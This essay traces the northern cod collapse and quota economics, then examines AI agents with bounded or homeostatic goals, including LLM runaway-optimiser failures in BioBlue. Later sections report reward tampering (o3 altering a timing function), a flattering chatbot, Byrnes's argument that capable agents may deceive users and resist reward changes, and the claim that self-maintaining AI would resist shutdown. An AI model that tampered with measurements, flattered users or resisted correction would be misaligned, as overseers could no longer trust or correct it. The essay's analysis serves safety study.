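In 1986 the survey found far more cod than in the previous two years. A stock can't grow that fast, so the scientists reasonably concluded that the survey had probably missed many cod in 1984 and 1985. The water had been unusually cold in those years, and the survey had also found fewer flatfish, which boats hardly fished. With the survey now closer to the catch rates, the 1987 assessment put the cod aged four and over at about 1.5 million tonnes. Later data showed that the 1986 survey result was a fluke,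 and the scientists cut their estimate for that year by about 40 percent.

### Why trawlers kept finding fish

A trawler's catch rate is a proxy for the number of fish in the sea, and it can be a poor one because skippers don't fish at random. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* offers an explanation of how this affected the cod, describing a small, constant number of dense patches that draw in fish from the thinner areas around them. As the stock shrank, the thinner areas emptied while the dense patches stayed full. The proportion of tows that brought up more than 500 kilograms of cod held at about 1.5 percent until 1992, then fell to zero.

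Suppose the catch rate is proportional to the square root of the stock. If the stock falls by 75 percent, from 1,000,000 tonnes to 250,000, the catch rate falls by only 50 percent, because the square root of a quarter is a half. Managers who assume the catch rate is proportional to the stock itself will think that 500,000 tonnes remain. Their 20 percent rule will then allow a catch of 100,000 tonnes, which is 40 percent of the actual stock.

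Better equipment also distorted the catch rates, which more than tripled between 1978 and 1985. Baird and colleagues attribute part of the rise to a more efficient fleet. The cod also moved. *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)* reports that every index, including the research survey, rose in the south while the stock as a whole declined. Even a measure that didn't depend on fishing boats could therefore mislead anyone who looked at only part of the area.

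Inshore fishers set traps and nets near the coast and wait for the cod to arrive. *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics* found that their catch rates fell by 40 percent for traps and 75 percent for gillnets over the 12 years to 1991, even though they were fishing harder. Their total catch dropped from 113,000 tonnes in 1982 to 72,000 in 1986, while the offshore catch rose from 117,000 to 179,000. Harris thought the government's scientists might have heeded the inshore fishers' doubts if they had been less committed to the idea that their strategy was working.

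Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, disputes part of this account. He tried other relationships between catch rates and stock size, and re-estimated the stock from the research survey alone. He agrees that the catch rates inflated the estimates in some years, but finds no evidence that the assumed relationship was a significant factor in the collapse. The square root is therefore best read as an example of how such a measure can fail. For northern cod, the 1986 survey and the choice of a midpoint may have mattered as much.

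### From warning to closure

By early 1989 the scientists had a better method and two more years of data. They calculated that F0.1 now allowed a catch of only 125,000 tonnes, less than half the previous quota of 266,000. The minister chose 235,000 tonnes, and Emery quotes his aim to "minimize job losses and maintain the stock close to its present size."

The second half of that aim still tied the limit to the stock's growth, since the scientists expected a catch of 235,000 tonnes to leave the stock no smaller a year later. But it allowed no margin for error. Harris's panel reported in February 1990 that fishing had killed cod at twice the intended rate or more since 1977. Good breeding years had hidden this until about 1984. The panel urged an immediate cut, but the government said it could not reduce the 1990 quota any further. Some forecasts were still hopeful, including U.S. GLOBEC's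 *Northern Cod*, which predicted that the stock would grow if catches stayed near 200,000 tonnes a year.

| Year | Quota (tonnes) | Catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 266,000 | 269,000 |
| 1989 | 235,000 | 253,000 |
| 1990 | 199,000 | 219,000 |
| 1991 | 190,000 | 150,000 |

In 1991 the boats could no longer find enough cod to fill the quota. By 1992, according to provisional figures that Emery gives, scientists put the spawning stock at between 72,000 and 110,000 tonnes, down from about 400,000 four years earlier. That July the government closed the fishery for what it expected to be two years.

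The fishery had supported about 31,000 jobs and was worth more than $700 million to the Canadian economy in 1991. Medicine Hat News describes the closure as the largest mass layoff in the country's history. If the fleet had caught 125,000 tonnes a year from 1989 to 1991, it would have left about 250,000 more tonnes of cod in the sea, but nobody can say how many of those fish would have survived.

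Fishing may not have been the only thing killing cod. The water was extremely cold, and the stock of capelin, the small fish that cod mainly eat, collapsed in 1991. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that natural mortality peaked at a rate of 2.5 around 1992 to 1994, enough to kill about 92 percent of adult cod in a year without any fishing. Some of these deaths may have been unreported catches, which *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics* suggests could have trebled among inshore fishers.

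Hamilton and Haedrich (1999) agree with researchers who think overfishing alone best explains the collapse. They note that large areas of water remained warm enough for cod, although the cold may have crowded the fish together and made them easier to catch. On either view the quotas were too high, because even if the cold contributed to the collapse, they had left the stock no margin for bad conditions.

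### The reopening

The simple model overestimates how quickly a depleted stock recovers. If fishing stopped when the imaginary stock was down to 50,000 tonnes, the stock would recover to 500,000 tonnes in just over seven years. The real cod stayed scarce for decades, even though fishing was light. From 2017 to 2024, the cod stock had almost no growth beyond what it needed to hold its size. In the model, only a stock near K grows that slowly, so r and K had evidently changed.

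The government lifted the moratorium in 2024, after its scientists had revised their model and the limit below which they consider the stock critical. Under the new limit, the cod were no longer in the critical zone. The estimated weight of spawning cod has since risen from 338,000 tonnes in 2024 to 542,000 in 2026. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) announced in June that the commercial quota would rise from 38,000 tonnes to 59,000, and described the stock as healthy for the first time since 1992.

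"Healthy" here means above 80 percent of the stock size that would give the maximum sustainable yield. The 2026 assessment gives a 70 percent probability that the cod have passed that mark, roughly 475,000 tonnes. In the late 1970s managers hoped to rebuild the spawning stock to between 1.2 and 1.8 million tonnes. The two figures come from different models and are only roughly comparable, but Fisheries and Oceans Canada itself acknowledges that it has repeatedly lowered its reference points, and that the stock's status has therefore improved more than the amount of fish alone would justify.

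Lower reference points may be correct if the sea now supports fewer cod, because a target from the 1970s would then be out of reach however little people fish. But if the poor conditions are temporary, managers who lower the reference points may come to accept a depleted stock as normal. The growth of the stock still limits the catch, but scientists have to estimate that growth from a short record made under changing conditions.

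The current estimates also have weak points. Scientists tag cod and ask fishers to return the tags, so more fishing should bring in more tags. Catches have risen but tag returns haven't, and nobody knows why. The scientists left out tagging data collected since 2020 because they conflicted with the surveys and made the estimates unstable. The 2025 survey was also incomplete.

The government says the new quota is part of a total harvest of 12 percent, which would be about 65,000 tonnes. The closest scenario in the assessment gives a 44 percent chance that the spawning stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026, and a 5 percent chance that it will be back in the critical zone. Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, remains concerned about how the larger quota will affect the stock's long-term sustainability.

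The fishers' union, FFAW-Unifor, has pointed to strong catch rates, including a trip that landed more than 60,000 pounds of cod in three days. When fishers work harder and catch less, as the inshore crews did in the 1980s, the stock is probably in trouble. Strong catches are much weaker evidence that fish are plentiful, because boats can fill their nets from the last dense patches.

### What a binding limit is worth

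Once a catch limit stops people from catching fish they could sell at a profit, permission to catch a tonne becomes valuable. Suppose cod sells for $2,000 a tonne. The first tonne costs $500 to catch, and every 1,000 tonnes caught raises the cost of the next tonne by $10. With no limit, boats would keep fishing until the next tonne cost $2,000 to catch, which would happen at 150,000 tonnes. Under a limit of 100,000 tonnes, the next tonne would cost $1,500 to catch, so permission to catch it would be worth $500.

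Economists call this $500 the shadow price of the limit, which means the gain from loosening it by one unit:

shadow price = price of a tonne of cod − cost of catching one more tonne

If the government divides the limit into individual quotas and lets owners trade them, a one-tonne quota should rent for about the same amount per year. An owner who spends $1,700 to catch a tonne makes $300 by fishing but $500 by renting the quota to someone who can catch fish for less. The fleet then catches the same amount of fish at a lower cost. Owners also don't have to race each other to sea, because each owner's share is secure. Some methods for training AI agents to stay within limits use similar prices as penalties.

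A limit above what boats would catch anyway has a shadow price of zero. The first quotas for northern cod were this high. In 1974 the quota was 657,000 tonnes and boats caught about 372,000, so nobody would have paid for permission to catch more.

The rental price shows how scarce the permits are, but not whether the stock can support the catch they allow. With a limit of 120,000 tonnes in the same example, permits would rent for $300 and the market could work smoothly while the stock ran down. The value of a permanent quota, however, depends on future catches, so an owner who expects the stock to collapse has a reason to ask for a lower limit now. This incentive is weaker for owners who are deep in debt or about to retire, and it doesn't correct a mistaken estimate that everyone believes.

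### Do tradable quotas prevent collapse?

Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, examined catches from 11,135 fisheries between 1950 and 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed once its catch fell below 10 percent of its previous maximum. By 2003, collapse was about half as common among the 121 fisheries with tradable quotas or similar rights as among the rest. The difference persisted when they allowed for the possibility that governments had introduced quotas in fisheries that were already healthier.

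Catch is a doubtful measure of collapse, as northern cod shows. If a fishery counts as collapsed when its catch falls below 10% of its peak, the threshold for northern cod is about 81,000 tonnes. Boats still landed 150,000 tonnes in 1991, a year before the closure, so the fishery hadn't collapsed by this measure. In 2025 they landed 28,000 tonnes because the quota was small, so the fishery would count as collapsed even though the government was about to declare the stock healthy.

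Melnychuk, Essington and colleagues (2012), in *Can catch share fisheries better track management targets?*, used scientific assessments of 345 stocks instead and separated fleet-wide quotas from limits on fishing effort, which Costello and colleagues had not done. Fishers overexploited 41 percent of stocks where governments limited only effort, such as days at sea, 13 percent where the whole fleet had a single quota, and 9 percent where individuals or groups held shares of the quota. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from limiting the catch at all. Dividing the quota into shares kept catches closer to it from year to year, but neither fleet-wide quotas nor shares had a detectable effect on the amount of fish in the sea. A stock's region mattered more than how its managers divided the catch.

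These results suggest that tradable quotas are a good way to enforce a limit and lower the cost of fishing within it. They are weaker evidence that trading saves fish. Canada's cod would have needed a lower limit under any system.

### What a cod quota leaves out

A catch limit for one species accounts for everything else in the sea only through r and K. If scarce food halved r to 0.2 in the earlier example, the maximum sustainable yield would fall to 50,000 tonnes. A quota of 100,000 tonnes that had been sustainable for years would then be twice what the stock could replace. Harris warned in 1990 that fishing for capelin, shrimp or crab was bound to affect cod, and that nobody knew how many seals were eating them.

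Canada's scientists have since built capelin into their cod model, where it accounts for most of the estimated natural mortality since 2010. The government also kept the capelin quota at 14,533 tonnes in 2026, partly to leave food for the cod. These changes take account of the cod's need for capelin, but seabirds and whales eat capelin too, and a limit designed to feed cod does not ensure that enough is left for them.

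Fishing communities are a harder case because their interests can favor either a higher or a lower quota. In 1989 the government allowed a larger catch to protect jobs, and three years later nearly all of those jobs were gone. A strict limit would have eliminated many of them sooner. Managers can work out from the growth of the stock how much fish is available in the long run, but not how much hardship a village should bear this year to keep it available.

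It also can't show who should do the fishing. Free trade in quotas tends to move them to whoever can fish most cheaply, and those people may not live in small ports with no other industry. Harris recommended that Canada take account of the "vital needs" of such places when it divided the catch. The 2026 plan reserves 70 percent of the quota for inshore boats, down from 80 percent the year before, and 10 percent for Indigenous and other special allocations. Most of the share that inshore boats lost went to larger vessels. Because the total quota grew, inshore boats are still allowed 41,300 tonnes, up from 30,400.

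## Agents that keep several needs within bounds

A cod quota is meant to keep one quantity from falling too low. An animal has to regulate many at once, such as its water, blood sugar and temperature, and most of them can also rise too high. Biologists call this regulation homeostasis. The right value for each quantity is its set point, and both too little and too much are bad. Some AI researchers want to give artificial agents goals like this, hoping that an agent will stop pursuing something once it has enough.

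### Reward as relief from need

In 2014 the neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a mathematical version called homeostatic reinforcement learning. They define an animal's drive as the distance between its internal state and its set points. Its reward for an action is the amount by which the action reduces that drive. With two needs and ordinary straight-line distance:

drive = √((set point 1 − level 1)² + (set point 2 − level 2)²)

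reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose the two needs are food and water, both set points are 10, and the animal is at (10, 4). It has enough food but is six units short of water, so its drive is 6.

| What the animal consumes | New state | New drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units of water | (10, 7) | 3 | 3 |
| 6 units of water | (10, 10) | 0 | 6 |
| 12 units of water | (10, 16) | 6 | 0 |
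| 3 units of food | (13, 4) | 6.7 | −0.7 |

A conventional reward of one point per unit would be highest for the twelve units of water, which leave the animal as badly off as before. The homeostatic reward is also higher when the animal attends to both needs. From (4, 4), three units of water earn 1.8 points, while one and a half units each of food and water earn 2.1.

An agent can't increase its total reward by creating a need and then satisfying it. The animal loses 6 points by going thirsty and gains the same 6 by drinking. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, so if a reward one step later counts for 90 percent of its value, the drink is worth only 5.4 points and the animal loses 0.6 overall. Keramati and Gutkin prove more generally that, with discounting, an agent gets the most reward by keeping its total discounted drive as low as possible.

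This guarantee depends on the agent knowing how its actions affect its internal state. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals estimate a food's effect from its taste because digestion is slow. An animal could then be rewarded for eating a calorie-free sweetener that leaves its need unmet.

An agent with several needs also has to divide its time among them. In the simulations in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), an agent that stays where one resource is plentiful brings its level of that resource towards the set point while its levels of the others fall.

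### Limits and prices

Engineers often specify limits separately from the reward. In a constrained Markov decision process, an agent moves from state to state by choosing actions, each of which has a reward and a cost. The agent must earn as much reward as it can while keeping its average cost within a limit.

Suppose a delivery robot can drive slowly, delivering 10 parcels an hour without collisions, or fast, delivering 16 with three collisions. It earns one point per parcel, and its owner allows an average of one collision an hour. The robot does best by driving fast a third of the time, which gives 12 parcels and one collision an hour.

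A common way to find this solution is to charge the robot for collisions and keep adjusting the charge:

score = reward − λ × (cost − limit)

The multiplier λ rises while the robot has more collisions than the limit allows and falls while it has fewer, though never below zero. Fast driving scores better when λ is below 2, and slow driving scores better when λ is above 2, so λ settles around 2. This value is the shadow price of the collision limit, which means the robot could deliver two more parcels if the owner allowed one more collision an hour.

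A fixed penalty does not adjust when circumstances change. With a penalty of 2.5 points per collision, the robot drives slowly, because fast driving scores only 8.5 against 10. If each parcel then becomes worth two points, fast driving scores 24.5 against 20, so the robot drives fast and has three collisions an hour. Under the limit, λ would rise to 4 and the robot would still average one collision an hour.

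This limit applies to an average, so the robot could still have no collisions all morning and several in a crowded street at noon. A robot that learns by trial and error also exceeds the limit until λ has risen far enough. If one collision could kill someone, the designer needs to remove dangerous actions from the robot's choices.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that optimising systems can't respect such absolute limits, because they treat them as weights to trade off against other things. This describes the fixed penalty well, but it applies less well to a system that can choose only from permitted actions, since no reward can lead it to take an action it doesn't have. However, the designer must be able to recognise the dangerous actions beforehand to exclude them.

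Homeostatic rewards also permit trades between needs. Moving from (10, 4) to (13, 8) reduces the drive from 6 to 3.6, so the animal would overeat by three units to get four units of water. If 13 were a fatal level of food, the distance formula would not account for that. Designers therefore add outer bounds. In a simulation from *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), an agent loses 0.003 units of energy per step and gains 0.1 from a meal, and the episode ends if its energy leaves the range from −1 to 1. An agent that started at zero would starve in about 333 steps without eating.

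*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) compares a cap with a congestion price in an experiment where agents based on GPT-4.1 Mini shared a limited resource and were told to maximise everyone's welfare. Efficiency averaged 0.83 with no cap, 0.90 with a cap the agents could see, 0.96 with a hidden cap and 0.97 with the congestion price. Agents that needed less than 30 units asked for exactly the visible cap in 16 of 256 decisions, compared with 2 of 256 when the cap was hidden, so a few may have treated the limit as a target. The researchers compared efficiency after the fact, and small differences may mean little.

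### Too much food on a small grid

Pihlakas and Pyykkö (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, built a set of simple tests for agents with bounded goals. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid with food and sometimes water, and loses points when its level of either is too low or too high. They tested several versions of three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, each trained for a million steps, and the language model GPT-4o mini, which learned only from the record of its own earlier steps. The table gives average scores per step.

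| Task | Random moves | Best trained agent | GPT-4o mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat as much as possible | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Keep food within range | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Keep food and water within range | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |

GPT-4o mini and the best trained agents matched the hand-written rules when more food was always better. They did no better than random movement when they had to stop once they had enough, even though the hand-written rules showed that the task was possible.

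The language model ran only one trial per task, for budget reasons, so its scores are weak evidence about language models. The trained agents had 100 trials. Their algorithms didn't learn to stop with the settings used, but other settings might have worked.

In another task, food grew back more slowly when little remained. The random agent beat every other agent, including the hand-written rules, because it took so long to find the food that the food had spread across the map. The rules did not include leaving food to regrow.

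### Language models over a hundred steps

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the grid and gave language models only the numbers. At each step, Claude 3.5 Haiku or GPT-4o mini read the current levels, its past actions and their rewards, and replied with an amount to consume. Each model did ten 100-step runs on each of four tasks.

Both models mostly kept a single level near its target despite random changes. With two independent levels, they often failed after a good start. In one run, GPT-4o mini managed both levels well for seven steps and then began adding too much to the second. From step 31, it increased the amount it added by five units at most steps (15, 20, 25, 30). By step 99 it was adding 325 units, and the level was 10,984 above its target of 100. The model earned 325 points for that step's consumption and lost more than 100,000 for the excess, and it could see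 both figures.

In another task, the models divided ten units per step between two goals with diminishing returns. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten into the first goal from step 11 on. By the task's formula, it earned about 254 points from harvesting over the run, whereas an even final balance would have earned about 337. In the last step alone, it also lost 460 points to the penalty for imbalance. An explicit hint to balance the goals improved performance, but some runs still failed.

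Instructions could also have the opposite effect. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) warns that models that protect living things in obvious dilemmas may destroy them when told to treat one metric as the sole objective.

In the fourth task, the agent took units from a renewable resource with a maximum stock of 20. An agent that lets the stock reach the maximum can take five units a step indefinitely. In one run, GPT-4o mini began repeating the sequence 2, 3, 4 when the stock was about 12 and was still repeating it after the stock had reached 20, so it took an average of only three units a step. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much.

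Pihlakas and Kuriakose think the failures resemble a runaway optimiser, an agent that pushes one quantity up without end. They suggest several possible causes, including training that adds up rewards linearly and models' tendency to imitate their own recent actions. Self-imitation seems to explain the most striking run better. GPT-4o mini continued an arithmetic sequence, whereas a model trying to maximise consumption would have asked for a million units at once, which nothing prevented. The 2, 3, 4 cycle also looks like copying, and in that run the model consumed too little. The cause would make little difference to someone who depends on the regulated level.

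The task design may also have encouraged overconsumption. The models earned a point for every unit they consumed, even when they needed none, whereas Keramati and Gutkin's formula rewards consumption only when it meets a need. The penalties outweighed these points, so overconsumption was still a mistake, but a version without the points would be a better test.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose report no failure rates. They found the failures by reading logs, and some runs succeeded throughout. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averages would hide failures that begin at different steps or affect different goals. They add that a model usually doesn't recover once it starts to fail. But a count of failed runs would not hide such failures. Without one, readers have to go through the published logs to find out how common the failures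 were.

The two models were also small, and larger models of the same period did better at a related task. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) put groups of agents in charge of a simulated fishery. Groups of GPT-4o mini agents exhausted the fishery within a month or two, while groups of GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 agents sustained it for all 12 months. The BioBlue failures may therefore reflect limited ability more than a lasting tendency of language models.

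Developers can use ordinary code for this kind of regulation instead of relying on the model. A few lines that add whatever is missing, and nothing when the level is high enough, would have kept both levels close to their targets. In *The Pro-Action Operator*, Gerpe connects a language model to six linked thermostats and describes their state in the model's prompt, without telling the model what to do. Agents with this system cooperated more with some opponents than with others in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. This shows that the combination can influence behaviour, but the game didn't test whether the agents could keep physical needs in range.

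### Rewards measured in the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton propose more broadly that agents should learn from grounded rewards, meaning signals that measure the effects of their actions, such as a person's heart rate, an exam result or the level of carbon dioxide in the air. They argue that agents limited to human judgements can't discover much that people don't already know. A rater who approves a recipe without cooking it, for example, may be wrong.

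A user would still set the general aim. Someone who wants to get fitter might have an agent whose reward combines heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. A neural network would choose the combination, and the user's feedback would adjust it. Silver and Sutton think people could correct a badly chosen reward through such feedback before it did serious damage, even in the thought experiment where a machine turns the Earth's resources into paperclips.

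Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that the proposal has an unsolved alignment problem. A sufficiently capable agent could get a better heart-rate reading by tampering with the monitor, and better feedback by deceiving or pressuring the user. It would also have a reason to stop people from changing its reward, because its current plans would score worse after the change. Trial and error would then fail to correct the agents that most needed it. Byrnes thinks that human kindness depends partly on innate social drives, and that nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that produces something similar in a powerful AI.

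Both sides have evidence. OpenAI withdrew its flattering chatbot within days, much as Silver and Sutton would hope, but the chatbot had no way to resist. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the function that timed its programs, so interference with a measurement is already a practical problem. The dispute is mainly about whether people will still be able to correct their agents as they become more capable.

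Even without tampering, measuring a signal in the world does not establish its safe limits. The weight of cod landed at a quay is such a signal, and a fleet that maximised it would wipe out the stock. Managers can set a limit only by working out how much the remaining fish can replace. A resting heart rate that falls from 80 to 60 beats a minute may show that someone is getting fitter, but a fall to 20 is an emergency, and a monitor measures both accurately. The safe range comes from knowledge of what a body needs to keep working, and someone has to put that knowledge into the reward.

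### Goals that come from staying alive

Johannes Jaeger and his co-authors doubt that anyone can supply such knowledge in full. In *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024), they argue that a living thing gets its goals from having to maintain itself. A bacterium dies if it stops rebuilding its membrane and enzymes, so sugar matters to it whether or not anyone has defined sugar as a reward. In their view, an algorithm works in a small world where a programmer has defined the possible states and goals. An organism has to pick out what is relevant from an unlimited number of things before it can solve a problem, and they argue that no algorithm can fully capture this ability.

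If they are right, homeostatic reinforcement learning imitates the result of self-maintenance without its source. The simulated animal's water level matters to it because a formula contains the number 10. A bacterium needs energy however anyone describes it, but the simulated animal's need for water would disappear if someone deleted the formula.

Gershman (2025) notes in *Subjective functions* that the standard mathematics can accommodate needs that seem internal, because a designer can treat hunger as part of the environment's state and the agent is then an ordinary reinforcement learner. Jaeger and his co-authors could answer that the important step was the designer's decision to put hunger in the state. That reply is persuasive for today's simulations, but it doesn't show that a machine could never acquire such a need. A robot that had to find its own power and replace its own worn parts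 would face real consequences if it neglected either task, even if it ran on ordinary software.

It is also unclear how far organisms set their own goals. No animal chose to find sugar pleasant; it inherited the preference from ancestors that survived. Gershman asks why an agent that could choose its own rewards would not make every state blissful, and suggests that in nature an animal that enjoyed falling off cliffs would not live long. Natural selection therefore fills some of the role that a designer has in setting an algorithm's rewards, though without intent.

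The more serious objection for safety is that self-maintenance protects only the agent itself. A tapeworm regulates its own condition very well while harming its host. An AI system whose goals came from having to persist would presumably care about its power supply, and would have a reason to resist anyone who wanted to switch it off.

### Who chooses the set points?

In a simulation, the designers choose the bounds. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) makes an agent immobile when its energy falls below −0.7 and ends the episode when it falls below −1. These thresholds serve the experiment and don't come from any real body.

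Real bodies offer better guidance, but people still have to interpret it. In the ACCORD trial, which researchers in the United States and Canada reported in 2008, doctors set an unusually low blood sugar target for about half of some 10,000 people with type 2 diabetes. In that group 257 people died, compared with 203 in the group with the ordinary target, and the researchers stopped the intensive treatment early. They could not tell whether the low blood sugar or the treatment needed to reach it caused the harm. Either way, pursuing the target was bad for these patients, even though it was bounded and accurately measured.

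Measurement could correct that error because everyone agreed that the patients should live. It helps less when a set point determines how something is divided between people. An agent that runs a shared heating system can learn from measurements which temperatures are dangerous, but not whether to choose 19 degrees to suit one resident or 23 to suit another.

### Extreme steps towards a modest target

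A bounded target doesn't by itself make an agent's actions modest. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a machine whose goal is to make a fixed number of paperclips. After making them, it keeps checking its count because it can never be completely certain that the count is right.

The same can happen with a homeostatic agent. Suppose an agent has all the water it needs, but there is a 1 percent chance that the supply will fail and leave it six units short. Its expected drive is 0.01 × 6 = 0.06. Building a reserve tank might reduce the risk to 0.1 percent and the expected drive to 0.006. Guarding the tank, and then buying the river, could reduce both further. Because each step lowers the expected drive, an agent that faces no penalty for effort will take them all.

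But all these steps together can reduce the expected drive by at most 0.06, so a penalty of 0.1 for starting any such project would stop the agent. No fixed penalty would stop an agent whose reward keeps growing with each additional litre. *Research agenda for training aligned AIs* claims that goals of this kind would curb extreme optimisation, and the example supports a limited version of that claim. If the risk recurred every day for a thousand days, the steps could reduce the total expected drive by up to 60, without discounting, and a penalty of 0.1 would no longer be enough.

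A constrained decision process can avoid this spiral by allowing a stated level of risk. If the designer allows a 1 percent chance of a shortage, the agent gains nothing by reducing the risk further, because meeting the limit by a wider margin adds nothing to its objective. Picking at random from a range of adequate plans, as a quantilizer does, would also make an elaborate plan less likely. With either approach, the agent's main reward still determines what it does with its remaining effort.

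### Needs that nobody listed

Bounded goals do give some protection to attributes that the designer forgot. The recommender in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model drove diversity and well-being to zero because it kept raising advertising revenue and engagement quality. Suppose it has a set point for those two attributes instead and stops when it reaches them. Starting from a true utility of 18, with the same limit on resources and equal losses of diversity and well-being, the results are:

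| Set point for revenue and engagement quality | Left for diversity and well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 each | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 each | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 each | 16 |

A system with modest set points stops before it does much damage, even though they don't cover diversity or well-being, but one with ambitious set points does nearly as much damage as a maximiser. The protection comes from the slack left once the listed needs are met, so it disappears when those needs are hard to meet. In a drought, an agent that is short of water will take it from wherever it can, including from a neighbour whose thirst its drive doesn't take into account.

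In the simulations in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, that neighbour is a partner that can't reach the food. The agent learned to feed its partner when the partner's hunger raised the agent's own drive, but not when it could only observe the partner's condition.
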